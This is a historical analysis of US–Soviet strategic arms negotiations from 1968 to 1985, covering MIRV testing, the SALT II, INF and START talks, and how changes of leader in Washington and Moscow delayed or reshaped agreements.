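While the two governments waited, the United States kept testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The first test was on 16 August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) cites a memorandum in which Alexander Haig, on Kissinger's staff, counted seven flights of MIRVed Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and 21 more planned by June 1970. If the Air Force spaced those 21 flights evenly, about nine fell between Rogers' offer and the opening of the talks in Helsinki. Deployment began in 1970.

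Satellites and radar could detect a MIRV test in flight. But once a country had tested enough to rely on the weapon, an outsider could no longer tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. Only on-site inspectors could settle that, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. A test ban was therefore the practical way to stop MIRVs, but each test made a ban less useful.

Kieninger thinks the first months of 1969 offered a unique chance. The two sides were close to parity, and the Soviet Union was years from having MIRVs of its own. It began deploying them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Some Americans saw the opportunity at the time. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon in April to propose an immediate halt to tests, and Smith's agency proposed a general freeze called "Stop Where We Are". It estimated that 79 per cent of American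 land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 with the freeze, compared with 44 per cent without an agreement. Nixon raised the idea himself at the June council meeting. "Why not stop testing for a year?" he asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. "Would it bother you?" Wheeler said it would. In July Smith passed on talk from lower-level Soviet officials that Moscow would agree to a test ban quickly, though he called it "irresponsible chit-chat".

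The sceptics' best argument is that Nixon could have suspended MIRV tests by announcement, without talks. Brooke wanted him to, but Kissinger advised against it because a moratorium would limit his options. Both Nixon and Kissinger counted on MIRVs to preserve an American advantage. It is also unclear whether Moscow would have agreed to stop. It had rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was behind in missiles, and in 1969 it was behind in MIRVs. After the delegations began discussing MIRVs in the spring of 1970, each side offered a ban that the other was bound to refuse. The Americans required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version would have left both countries free to keep testing.

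On this evidence, opening the talks at the end of July 1969 would have made little difference, because the same president would have sent the delegation. The talks planned for 30 September 1968, which never opened, had offered a better chance of a MIRV ban. Testing had only just begun, and although Johnson's position did not include a ban, the delegation had orders to refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the preparations, believes that Johnson and his secretary of state would have been ready to propose a complete ban. The invasion of Czechoslovakia was the main reason that chance was lost. The election then brought in a president who wanted MIRVs, and this affected the prospects for a ban more than the months his review took.

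### START at the end of Reagan's term

Reagan hoped to sign START before he left office in January 1989. He and Gorbachev had agreed on the basic counting rules at their Washington summit in December 1987, and their delegations worked on the text for much of 1988. The tenth round of talks ended that November, shortly after the election, with the treaty unfinished.

In June 1989 Brent Scowcroft, who was again national security adviser, the post he had held under Ford in 1976, sent Bush a staff paper on the arms talks the new administration had inherited (Scowcroft, 1989, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). The American and Soviet delegations had a 400-page joint draft, with brackets around the passages they still disputed. They had agreed to limit each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them. Ballistic missiles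 could carry no more than 4,900 of those warheads, and the largest land-based missiles, which only the Soviet Union had, no more than 1,540.

The remaining disputes were serious, and the election had not caused them:

- The Soviet Union wanted to limit cruise missiles launched from the sea, and the United States refused.
- The United States wanted to ban land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which the Soviet Union was already deploying.
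- The two sides could not agree on how many cruise missiles to count for each bomber.
- The Soviet Union would not sign START without an American assurance about the ABM Treaty.

The election calendar played some part in 1988. The Americans completed their position on space weapons only late in the tenth round, and they presented one element of it on 28 October, eleven days before the vote. In staff papers that Scowcroft sent to Bush, officials wrote that Soviet negotiators in the space talks seemed to be putting off serious discussion in the hope that a new administration, or pressure from Congress, would weaken the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. The Americans had an interest in reading Soviet behaviour this way, but they could point out that the Soviet side had refused to work on a joint draft in the space talks even though it was working on one in START.

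### The pause

Three days before his inauguration, Bush wrote to Gorbachev that he and his advisers needed time to "think through the entire range of issues", especially arms control. He said he did not mean to slow or reverse the progress of the previous two years. Kissinger, by then a private citizen, carried the letter to Moscow. The Center for History and New Media's *President-Elect Bush Informs Mikhail Gorbachev of His Need for Time* reproduces the letter and recounts what followed. In February Bush ordered a strategic review. Observers called the months after it "the pause", and Gorbachev complained that the negotiations were losing momentum.

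The arms control part of the review began in March with National Security Review 14 (NSR 14), the equivalent of Kissinger's study directive of 1969. The council took up the basic aims of the Nuclear and Space Talks on 25 May. In June the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, met three times to discuss the details of START. At the second meeting, on 7 June, the deputies still had five options for counting air-launched cruise missiles and six for limiting missiles kept in storage. The council met again on 14 and 15 June, and Bush approved the American positions on 19 June.

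Official sources disagree about when the talks resumed. Bush's *Statement on the Resumption of the Soviet-United States Nuclear and Space Arms Negotiations* (1989) announced on 19 June that the eleventh round was opening that day, and Scowcroft's briefing papers had given the same date in advance. The Office of the Historian gives 21 June. Bush's date is probably right, which would mean he approved the negotiators' instructions on the day they needed them, much as Nixon had approved his with only five days to spare. By either date, the talks resumed five months after the inauguration and about seven months after the delegations last met, in November.

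The change of president accounts for almost all of the five-month delay that followed the inauguration. The two-month recess before the inauguration was no longer than usual, so the delegations could have expected to meet again in January. No invasion or walkout blocked the talks in 1989, and the Soviet side was pressing to continue.

### How much of the position changed

When the deputies met on 7 June, they had two criteria for deciding what to reopen, which Davis (1989) described in *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff*. Officials had looked for existing proposals that the United States could not live with if Moscow accepted them, and for issues "where we see an opportunity to put a Bush imprint on START". Davis noted that some options met neither criterion and were included because an agency wanted them.

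The second aim gives a new president a reason to change terms that already work, simply because his predecessor negotiated them. But there is little sign that Bush acted on it that June. In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft told him that the package was "not as formidable as it looks". On four of the six issues, he recommended keeping the existing American position: the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers, the rules for bomber weapons, and the two main questions in the space talks. On mobile missiles, he advised waiting until Congress had voted on Bush's own plans to build some. His advice on missiles in storage was also provisional, pending a decision on how many the United States needed.

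Bush's staff also recommended smaller changes. One would let Richard Burt, the chief negotiator, hint at flexibility on a separate ceiling for warheads on land-based missiles. Another would drop a demand to protect the right to shuttle missiles among many shelters, which the Pentagon had no programme to do. In his statement of 19 June, Bush said that the new instructions "reaffirm much of the treaty text" of the previous administration. His main addition was a proposal that the two sides agree on some verification measures and start using them before the treaty was complete. He also reserved the right to introduce new initiatives later.

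In 1989 the two sides returned to their earlier terms as soon as the delegations met, so they lost no more time than the gap between talks. The effects lasted much longer when Carter in 1977 and Reagan in 1981 reopened what their predecessors had agreed.

The review had also left the largest questions until last. According to the staff paper for the 15 June meeting, the officials working on NSR 14 had gone through specific negotiating positions but had not systematically re-examined the principles behind them. Bush and his council took up those principles in the last week, at meetings on 14 and 15 June.

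### The case for caution

The staff papers of June 1989 set out several reasons for Bush's advisers to hesitate. The United States was proposing to ban mobile missiles while Bush was asking Congress to pay for two kinds of them. START would also let the United States keep more than 9,000 strategic weapons, because it would count a bomber with many bombs as carrying a single warhead. The real cut would be 25 to 30 per cent, while the public believed that the treaty would cut strategic weapons by half, to 6,000. The rules for counting bomber weapons also rested partly on a plan for 132 B-2 stealth bombers, and it was no longer certain that the Air Force would get them on schedule.

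Verification worried the staff most. American negotiators were demanding the ability to detect virtually any cheating on missiles, which no amount of money or inspection could provide for some of the limits they had proposed. The staff expected the Senate to concentrate on this point, and a president who signed quickly might have had to defend to sceptical senators a treaty his own officials knew was inconsistent. Some of Bush's advisers objected more broadly that Reagan had been foolhardy to move away from nuclear deterrence.

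Officials had made a similar argument in 1969. A memorandum of 23 May, in the National Security Archive's *Comments on Strategic Exchange Analysis* (1969), suggested that Moscow might want an agreement to legitimise an increase in its forces, and concluded that American preparations should be "measured, orderly and thorough". According to Kissinger, even Dobrynin said in June that the Soviet Union preferred to deal with careful planners because they were more predictable.

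The argument is stronger for 1969. Nixon had no agreed text to build on, and his officials had to work out what they could accept before they could propose anything. Bush's officials found real problems, but they returned to Geneva with most of them unsolved. They still proposed to ban mobile missiles, and Bush had made that position more contradictory by committing that spring to build two such missiles. If Burt could negotiate in June with those questions open, he could probably have begun earlier. Bush had nominated him on 2 February, and Senate confirmation and basic instructions would inevitably have taken some time. After that, his delegation could have worked on the 400 pages of draft treaty while the council debated the rest.

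## Reopening agreed terms in 1977 and 1981–82

Unlike Bush in 1989, Jimmy Carter reopened the terms he had inherited. His administration had proposals ready in nine weeks, but the numbers differed from those Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok. Moscow refused the proposals within two days, and Carter did not return to the main Vladivostok limits until late September. Reagan paused for longer than Bush and changed more than Carter did.

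### Why old concessions may lapse

Governments negotiate an arms treaty as a package, and each side concedes some points in return for concessions on others. A new president who withdraws a concession his predecessor made leaves the other government to decide whether to keep the one it made in return.

One example is the rule for counting missiles with MIRVs, which outsiders could not tell from other missiles once they were in their silos. In July 1975 Gromyko told Kissinger that if the Soviet Union had tested a type of missile with MIRVs even once, every missile of that type could count against the limit of 1,320. In return, Moscow expected limits on American cruise missiles. In February 1977 Carter proposed leaving cruise missiles out of the treaty. The Soviet leaders could keep offering the counting rule and risk the Americans taking it for granted and asking for more, or withdraw it and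 make the delegations redo much of the draft.

Brezhnev protested at once in a letter of 25 February, reproduced in *From the Journal of A. F. Dobrynin, Record of Conversation* (Dobrynin, 1977). He called the draft agreement "all interconnected" and said that removing any important element would wreck the rest. He asked how he should understand a return to a stage the two sides had passed long ago. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, handed the letter to Cyrus Vance, the new secretary of state. By Dobrynin's account, Vance read it twice, said that the president still approached some international problems too lightly, and added that he had not yet persuaded Carter how much cruise missiles mattered to Moscow. Ambassadors like to report that they have a sympathetic listener, so the wording may be Dobrynin's, but the account fits what Vance was hearing from his own diplomats.

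When one side reopens agreed terms, the other may start to question its own concessions. The Soviet Union had stopped insisting that American nuclear weapons stationed within reach of its territory count against the American total. When Vance came to Moscow in March, Gromyko questioned whether this had conceded too much and reserved the right to reconsider. He also asked Vance whether the Soviet Union should conclude that the next American government would throw away whatever the two sides agreed now. The exchange is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), a translation of the Soviet transcript.

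### Carter's numbers and Vladivostok's

Carter ordered a review of the SALT talks in a memorandum on 24 January 1977, four days after his inauguration (Brzezinski 1977). His directive on the American position is dated 24 March (Digital Library of Georgia 1977). Vance presented that position to Gromyko on 28 March. He had a "comprehensive" proposal, which Carter preferred, and a narrower one to fall back on.

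| | Vladivostok, November 1974 | Comprehensive proposal, March 1977 | SALT II as signed, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |
| Launchers with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200, or 1,320 including bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
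| Modern heavy land-based missiles | no cut | 150 | no increase above existing numbers (308 on the Soviet side) |
| New types of land-based missile | some limits | none allowed | one light type for each side |
| Flight tests of existing land-based missiles | no limit | six a year | no yearly limit |
| Cruise missiles on land and at sea | disputed | range up to 2,500 km | no deployment above 600 km until the end of 1981 |

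The alternative proposal kept the ceilings of 2,400 and 1,320 and left cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber for later talks. Unlike Ford's similar offer of February 1976, it had no interim limits on cruise missiles, so for the Soviets it was worse than an offer they had already rejected.

The comprehensive proposal would have required the United States to scrap at least 150 of its roughly 2,150 launchers and bombers and give up the MX, a large new missile it was developing. But the other limits fell mostly on the Soviet Union. The United States already had the 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs that the proposal allowed, while the Soviet Union was still deploying its own. Moscow would also have lost about half of its 308 heavy missiles, a class of weapon the United States did not have. The Americans would have kept the right to put cruise missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres on ships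 and on land, although Kissinger had been willing in January 1976 to accept a limit of 600 kilometres on those launched from submarines.

The proposal was popular inside the American government. President Carter told reporters that the State Department, the secretary of defence, the Joint Chiefs and the key members of Congress all thought it good and fair (Carter 1977, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*). Ford's offer of February 1976 had the same broad support at home, and it failed in Moscow for much the same reason.

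### Two warnings and a refusal

Vance described both proposals to Dobrynin a week before he presented them, according to the ambassador's record dated 21 March (Dobrynin 1977, *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*). Dobrynin told him that neither proposal gave a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive one looked even worse than the limited one. When Dobrynin asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange, Vance replied that the United States would cancel the MX. Vance added that the new administration did not consider itself completely committed to the old one's approach. Dobrynin answered that Moscow negotiated with the government of the United States, and that agreements would rest on weak ground if every new administration re-evaluated them.

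Vance said the position was not final and that the National Security Council would probably meet twice more. Before he left, the numbers became harder for Moscow to accept. Dobrynin had recorded ceilings of 2,000 launchers and 1,200 with MIRVs, and mentioned no separate limit on land-based missiles. The text Vance carried gave ranges reaching down to 1,800 and 1,100 and included the ceiling of 550.

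The American ambassador in Moscow, Malcolm Toon, had also warned Vance. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Toon recalled telling him, "This bird won't fly." He based the advice on what Soviet officials had been saying in public and in private.

On 30 March Gromyko told Vance that the proposals violated the Vladivostok understanding and could not serve as a basis for further talks. Brezhnev repeated the refusal to Vance that evening. Vance had expected objections to particular numbers and perhaps a counterproposal. *January–May 1977*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that he was angered by the "vehemence and finality" of the rejection, which came without "even a hint of a counterproposal". Carter told the press the same day that he was not discouraged and was "not in any hurry", and guessed that Moscow needed more time to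 study such a radical departure. A few days later, Carter pointed out that the proposals had been no shock, because Dobrynin had understood the principles of both proposals before the talks (Carter and Vance 1977, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*). That is true, but it also means that the White House had heard the Soviet objections in advance.

Carter's stand on human rights may have hardened Moscow's tone. He had written to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in February, and Brezhnev complained angrily about it in the same letter that dealt with cruise missiles. But Carter said he had no evidence that the Soviet leaders connected the two subjects, and Vance noted that Brezhnev had raised human rights in a separate meeting from the one on arms control. Moscow had also been making the same arguments about the numbers to Ford a year earlier. It would probably have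 refused these terms even if Carter had never mentioned Sakharov.

### Back to a Vladivostok-based treaty

The two governments were talking again within days. Vance and Dobrynin met in Washington in the first week of April (The Press, *Quiet start to new arms-cuts talks*, 1977), and Dobrynin then went to see Carter. *Memorandum From Robert Hunter of the National Security Council Staff* (Hunter, 1977) summarises the Soviet terms Dobrynin brought. SALT II would keep the Vladivostok levels, count bombers with cruise missiles as Kissinger had agreed in January 1976, and limit those missiles to a range of 2,500 kilometres. Cruise missiles on land and at sea could wait for a later treaty, SALT III, provided that neither side tested them. SALT II would also include a promise to start negotiating reductions promptly, and those reductions could take effect before SALT II expired.

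In May, Vance and Gromyko agreed in Geneva on a structure that accommodated both governments' aims. A treaty based on Vladivostok would last until 1985. A protocol of about three years would cover issues on which they could not agree longer-term limits, including land- and sea-based cruise missiles and mobile missiles. A joint statement would set the goals for SALT III. The Soviet side also offered to lower the ceiling of 2,400 by 150 during the life of the treaty. But in a televised statement at the end of the month, Brezhnev said there had been "no serious forward movement" and blamed the Americans for seeking unilateral advantage, according to The Press' *Brezhnev says U.S. has stalled talks* (1977).

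Carter conceded the remaining points that mattered most to Moscow when Gromyko visited the White House on 23 September. The Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977) shows that Carter dropped the demand to cut heavy missiles and accepted the figure of 308. He also accepted a ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed weapons, including bombers with cruise missiles, and asked for a limit of 1,200 on the missiles alone. For land-based missiles with MIRVs, he accepted the limit of 820 that Gromyko had offered the day before, instead of the 800 the Americans had requested. On the overall ceiling, Carter's figure of 2,160 was only 90 below Gromyko's 2,250.

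Gromyko's first reaction was that Carter's latest terms still favoured the United States, but all four ceilings in the 1979 treaty were under discussion that afternoon. The Soviet note-taker recorded that Gromyko had deliberately told Carter that earlier Soviet concessions would become invalid if the Americans returned to their old positions. Six months after Carter had set aside parts of the Vladivostok bargain, Moscow was still presenting its own half as revocable.

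By the measure used for every case in this report, the recovery time was eight months, from the inauguration to 23 September. The delegations were apart for less time, from November 1976 until May 1977.

### From September 1977 to the signature

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, 29 months after Carter took office. Getting back to the terms agreed at Vladivostok took at most eight of those months. Another fifteen passed before Vance and Gromyko met in Geneva just before Christmas 1978, hoping to finish, and the signing came nearly six months after that.

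The two sides spent much of the middle period of the talks on a dispute over cruise missiles that had begun under Ford. In September 1977 Carter wanted the range limit for cruise missiles on bombers to lapse with the protocol after three years, while Gromyko wanted it to last until 1985. Time reported that by December 1978 the two sides had a 62-page draft and were arguing about how many cruise missiles a bomber could carry. Moscow wanted no more than 20, the most that would fit on a B-52. The Pentagon was considering jumbo jets that could carry 80, and Vance asked for an average of about 30 per aircraft. The treaty limited the average to 28 and existing types of bomber to 20 each.

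The other late dispute came from a Soviet missile test in the Pacific in July 1978. Missiles under test radio engineering data to the ground, and each side listened to the other's signals to check compliance. The Soviet Union hid the data from this test with a complex code, and Vance insisted on banning such coding where it would hinder verification. The dispute had nothing to do with Vladivostok or with who was president, but it could arise only because the talks were still going on that summer.

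The opening to China may also have caused delay. On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would open full diplomatic relations with Beijing, and he invited China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, to Washington for late January. Vance and Gromyko met a week later but failed to finish the negotiations, and the Carter–Brezhnev summit tentatively planned for mid-January did not take place, as Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported. A connection is plausible because Brezhnev would have visited Washington a fortnight before Deng. But the encryption and bomber disputes were also unresolved. China can explain at most the five months between the planned summit and the actual one, and probably less.

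Carter's decision to reopen the terms does account for most of the first eight months. The terms Dobrynin described in April were already close in outline to the final treaty, and Carter spent the next five months trying for more, with some success. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) records Vance telling senators in November 1977 that the administration had moved the Soviet side "a considerable distance" towards ideas it had flatly rejected in March. The new agreement would make Moscow dismantle about 300 weapons and would limit Soviet land-based missiles with MIRVs for the first time. But Vance admitted that it would probably not stop the Soviet Union from eventually threatening the American missiles in their silos, although preventing that had been a main purpose of the deep cuts.

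Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter, in pursuit of a drastic reduction, "let go of the bird in his hand". This overstates how close Carter was to a deal, because Ford had not been able to close the same one. But the delay did shorten the Senate's time to consider the treaty before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Senators had six months, with the 1980 campaign already beginning, and would have had more than a year if the treaty had been ready eight months sooner, in October 1978. Even then, ratification would have been uncertain, since experts in December 1978 put the odds at no better than even.

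### Reagan's two openings

Reagan had campaigned in 1980 against SALT II, which he called fatally flawed, and he never asked the Senate to vote on it. His officials stayed in contact with Moscow. The State Department's Office of the Historian's *Index* to the documents of 1981–83 lists seven conversations about arms control between Dobrynin and Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, before Haig met Gromyko in September 1981. These conversations were not negotiations, however, and the administration had no negotiating position.

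The Reagan administration moved faster on intermediate-range missiles than on strategic arms because West European governments could not easily defend NATO's planned deployment to their voters without the talks that NATO had offered alongside it. Secretary of State Alexander Haig promised in May 1981 that the talks would begin by the end of the year.

Reagan announced the American offer, the *zero option*, at the National Press Club on 18 November 1981, twelve days before the talks opened in Geneva. The United States would cancel its Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and older SS-4s and SS-5s.

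The idea came from Europe. Some West German Social Democrats were uneasy about a deployment that their own chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had supported, and they hoped negotiation would bring the number of new missiles down to zero. The Pentagon adopted a stricter version. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a long-standing opponent of SALT, wanted Moscow to give up its missiles in Asia as well as those facing Europe. Haig thought it absurd to expect the Soviet Union to scrap missiles it had already paid for and deployed in return for the cancellation of American ones that did not yet exist. He preferred the lowest equal number both sides would accept. Reagan chose the Pentagon's version, which any voter could understand. Critics suspected that Perle liked it because Moscow would refuse.

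Unlike Carter's March proposal, the zero option reopened no agreed terms, because the preliminary talks of 1980 had settled none. The change of president delayed the INF talks by ten months, entirely because of the pause.

For strategic weapons, Reagan proposed in a speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982 that each side cut the warheads on its ballistic missiles by about a third, to 5,000, with no more than 2,500 of them on land-based missiles. Neither side would have more than 850 ballistic missiles. A second phase would limit throw-weight, the load that a missile force can lift, to a level below the American total.

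The proposal counted warheads instead of launchers, the basic unit of SALT. The change was sensible now that both sides had MIRVs, but the sub-limit on land-based missiles was as lopsided as Carter's had been. The Soviet Union kept about three-quarters of its missile warheads on land and would have had to scrap more than half of those. The United States kept less than a third of its missile warheads on land, a little over 2,100, and could have added more.

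The talks opened on 29 June 1982. That summer the Soviet delegation offered to lower the total of missiles and bombers to 1,800 if NATO gave up its planned deployment in Europe. This was 20 per cent below the final SALT II ceiling and used the same unit. Moscow was still treating the 1979 treaty as the starting point, while Washington was disregarding it. The delegations had to convert one offer into the other's terms before they could compare the two.

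The four dates for these cases are as follows.

| | SALT II under Carter | INF under Reagan | START under Reagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last formal session | November 1976 | autumn 1980 (preliminary talks) | June 1979 (SALT II) |
| Change of leader | 20 January 1977 | 20 January 1981 | 20 January 1981 |
| Next formal session | May 1977 | 30 November 1981 | 29 June 1982 |
| Return to the earlier terms | 23 September 1977 | no agreed terms to return to | never, as a basis for talks |
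| Gap in talks | under 4 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| Time to recover | 8 months | does not apply | no end date |

The new administration's own preparations account for most of the 17-month gap before START. The strategic delegations had already been idle for 19 months when Reagan took office, because the Senate had not acted on SALT II and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had frozen the rest of the process. A re-elected Carter would have faced the same Senate. The Polish government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, and when Haig met Gromyko in January he declined to set a date for strategic talks. But Reagan had no proposal ready until May, so Poland probably delayed the opening very little.

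### Cuts instead of ceilings

Reagan's defenders say the wait was worth it. SALT II would have let the United States increase its launchers and bombers from about 2,150 to 2,250, and it placed no overall limit on warheads. The 1991 treaty's limit of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads was close to the 5,000 Reagan had proposed nine years earlier. The 1987 INF Treaty was the zero option almost unchanged.

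Carter also proposed a limit of 150 heavy missiles, which Gromyko rejected in March 1977. The 1991 treaty set nearly the same limit. It allowed 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles, or 154 missiles at ten warheads each. A demand that the other side calls impossible can become acceptable later.

The critics answer that SALT II was also a way to reach cuts, and a quicker one. The joint statement signed with it committed both governments to seek "significant and substantial reductions" next. In a speech to Congress quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments*, Carter called the treaty "absolutely indispensable" for reaching much deeper cuts. Brezhnev and Gromyko had both said in early 1977 that they were ready to negotiate reductions as soon as SALT II was done. The Soviet government accepted the numbers Reagan proposed in 1981 and 1982 only under Gorbachev, who, on this view,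 might just as readily have accepted deep cuts from a SALT III delegation.

The Soviet transcript of March 1977 weakens the critics' case, though. Gromyko said that substantial reductions were impossible unless they took account of American nuclear forces near Soviet territory and the weapons of America's NATO allies, which the United States had always refused to count. The Soviet position had changed little by the mid-1980s, when Moscow proposed to halve long-range weapons. Its definition of these included American missiles and aircraft based in Europe but left out most of their Soviet counterparts, according to *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, a primer from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. SALT III negotiators would have faced the dispute over which weapons to count in their first round.

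Brezhnev would probably not have agreed to deep cuts in SALT III, but he might have agreed to modest ones. SALT II already lowered the limit to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, and Moscow's 1982 offer of 1,800 suggests that it could have gone somewhat lower if the missiles in Europe had been settled separately. By reopening the terms, Reagan most likely gave up these smaller, earlier cuts. He also gave the two delegations a new unit of measurement to argue over, which START eventually needed.

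### Keeping a treaty that neither side had ratified

The loss was smaller than it looks because both governments went on observing most of SALT II. Their legal obligation to do so was weak, since a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose only until it makes clear that it does not intend to ratify. According to FAS, Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty but kept the arrangement. At the end of May 1982, four weeks before the START talks opened, he promised to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements as long as Moscow showed equal restraint.

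Each side could check the other's compliance with existing means. Satellites could count the silos, submarines and bombers that the treaty limited, and the commission that handled complaints under SALT I still existed. Compliance also required little of the United States at first, because its forces in 1980 were already within the ceilings. The treaty also barred Moscow from adding warheads to its existing types of missile, including the heavy ones that worried the Pentagon most.

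Under this arrangement, the Soviet Union never made the reduction to 2,250 that the treaty required by the end of 1981, because the treaty was not in force. Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that Moscow was violating its commitment. He nevertheless decided in June 1985 to stay within the limits, and the Navy retired an older missile submarine to make room for a new one under the ceiling of 1,200 MIRVed missiles.

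Reagan changed course on 26 May 1986, when he said that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on "standards contained in the SALT structure". That November the Air Force put into service a bomber with cruise missiles that took the United States one over the treaty's ceiling of 1,320. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

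## Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko: the talks of 1982–1985

Between November 1982 and March 1985 three Soviet leaders died in office. In those 28 months the INF talks and START continued for a year, stopped for fifteen months, and resumed as part of the Nuclear and Space Talks. The dates of the deaths do not match the interruption well. Both delegations were in Geneva when Brezhnev died, and the two governments agreed to resume while Chernenko was still alive. Historians and officials have also blamed the interruption on the American missiles that reached Europe in November 1983, and on a Soviet decision to wait for the American election of 1984.

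### The year after Brezhnev

American officials had prepared for Brezhnev's death. In the summer of 1982 the CIA's monthly review of the Soviet Union, now in the Reagan Library's *Succession* file, forecast a general continuity in policy. Its analysts expected the new leader's colleagues to restrict his power at first, and thought his identity would matter less than the circumstances he faced. On 8 November Richard Pipes, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, sent the State Department an agenda to use if Brezhnev's successors signalled that they wanted to talk seriously. It listed new initiatives in the arms talks fourth, after Afghanistan, Poland and Cambodia.

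Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982, and two days later the Central Committee elected Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for fifteen years. Both sets of arms talks in Geneva finished their autumn rounds, and each held three more in 1983. Edward Rowny, who led the American START delegation, later recalled continuity on the Soviet side. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, kept his post until the talks stopped and returned in March 1985 to head the whole Soviet delegation.

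Moscow made more offers after Andropov took over than before, according to *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*, a critical study of his diplomacy. On 21 December 1982 he proposed to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to the number that Britain and France had, if the United States cancelled its deployment of new missiles there. By the study's figures, that meant 162 launchers. At three warheads per SS-20, the Soviet Union could have kept 486 warheads against 162 British and French ones. Washington had always refused to count its allies' weapons, and the offer led to no agreement.

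Andropov does not seem to have wanted a more generous bargain. The same study describes him as convinced that no agreement was possible while Reagan was in the White House. When the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, suggested in January 1983 that the Warsaw Pact freeze its military spending for two years, Andropov told him he was "categorically against" it. He also eventually dismissed the compromise that Nitze and Kvitsinsky worked out in the woods outside Geneva in July 1982. It would have allowed the Soviet Union 75 SS-20s in Europe and 90 in Asia, and the United States 75 cruise missile launchers and no Pershing IIs. When Kvitsinsky reported the idea to him in person, Andropov was interested enough to order a study of how to reply, but after talking to the military he called Kvitsinsky naive.

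Andropov was also ill almost from the start. According to the medical report published after his death, he began dialysis in February 1983. He still gained power at first, and by June he was chairman of both the Defence Council and the Supreme Soviet's presidium. Brezhnev had taken thirteen years to acquire both posts. Andropov's last public appearance was on 18 August, when he received a group of American senators at the Kremlin. Soviet media reported that he met a delegation from South Yemen on 28 September, but published no photographs and did not say where they met.

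### The walkout and the suspension

The Soviet government had warned for most of 1983 how it would respond if the American missiles were deployed. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told a rally in East Germany in April that a Soviet retaliatory strike could be the last for most of the countries that accepted them. At a Warsaw Pact meeting on 28 June, Andropov said that Moscow would end its moratorium on deploying more SS-20s and might move shorter-range missiles closer to NATO. On 24 October the defence ministry announced that it was putting such missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

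By September, people close to Andropov were also questioning the talks themselves. On the 19th, Vladimir Kryuchkov, deputy chairman of the KGB and a longtime associate of Andropov, told Erich Mielke, the head of the East German secret police, that "some comrades" doubted whether it made sense to continue negotiating. Mielke, who had just told Kryuchkov that his men were arresting about 150 pacifists a week, answered at once that the talks had to continue.

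On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. *Analiza stosunków radziecko-amerykańskich za rządów Konstantina Czernienki w latach 1984–1985* (Bielicki, 2025), a Polish study of relations under Chernenko, dates the Kremlin's final decision to give up the talks to this incident. However, the INF delegations were still meeting nearly twelve weeks later, so if Moscow did decide then, it delayed acting on the decision.

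The Soviet delegation left the INF talks on 23 November, immediately after the first American missiles arrived. START continued until 8 December, when the Soviet side ended the round without agreeing a date for the next one. This shocked its own negotiators, who had advised suspending only the INF talks while their government assessed the situation. Dobrynin, in Washington, took it to mean that Andropov had given up hope of any agreement with Reagan.

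### 1984 without delegations

Andropov died on 9 February 1984, and the Central Committee elected Konstantin Chernenko on 13 February. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign media, called this the longest interregnum in Soviet history. Its report of 17 February, also in the Reagan Library, did not determine whether the leaders had quarrelled over the succession or merely given Central Committee members time to reach Moscow.

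CIA analysts noted that Chernenko was on record as favouring dialogue with the United States, but expected him to keep to Andropov's general line. Vice President Bush brought a letter from Reagan to the funeral, met Chernenko for half an hour and thought the mood was good. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found Chernenko's reply of 23 February "generally moderate". According to the source notes to the State Department's *February 1984–June 1984*, Reagan held a secret meeting in the residence with a few advisers on 2 March, and wrote in his diary that "the time has come for me to meet with Chernenko along about July". That same day, Bielicki writes, Chernenko declared that the United States would have to take its missiles out of Europe before arms talks could resume.

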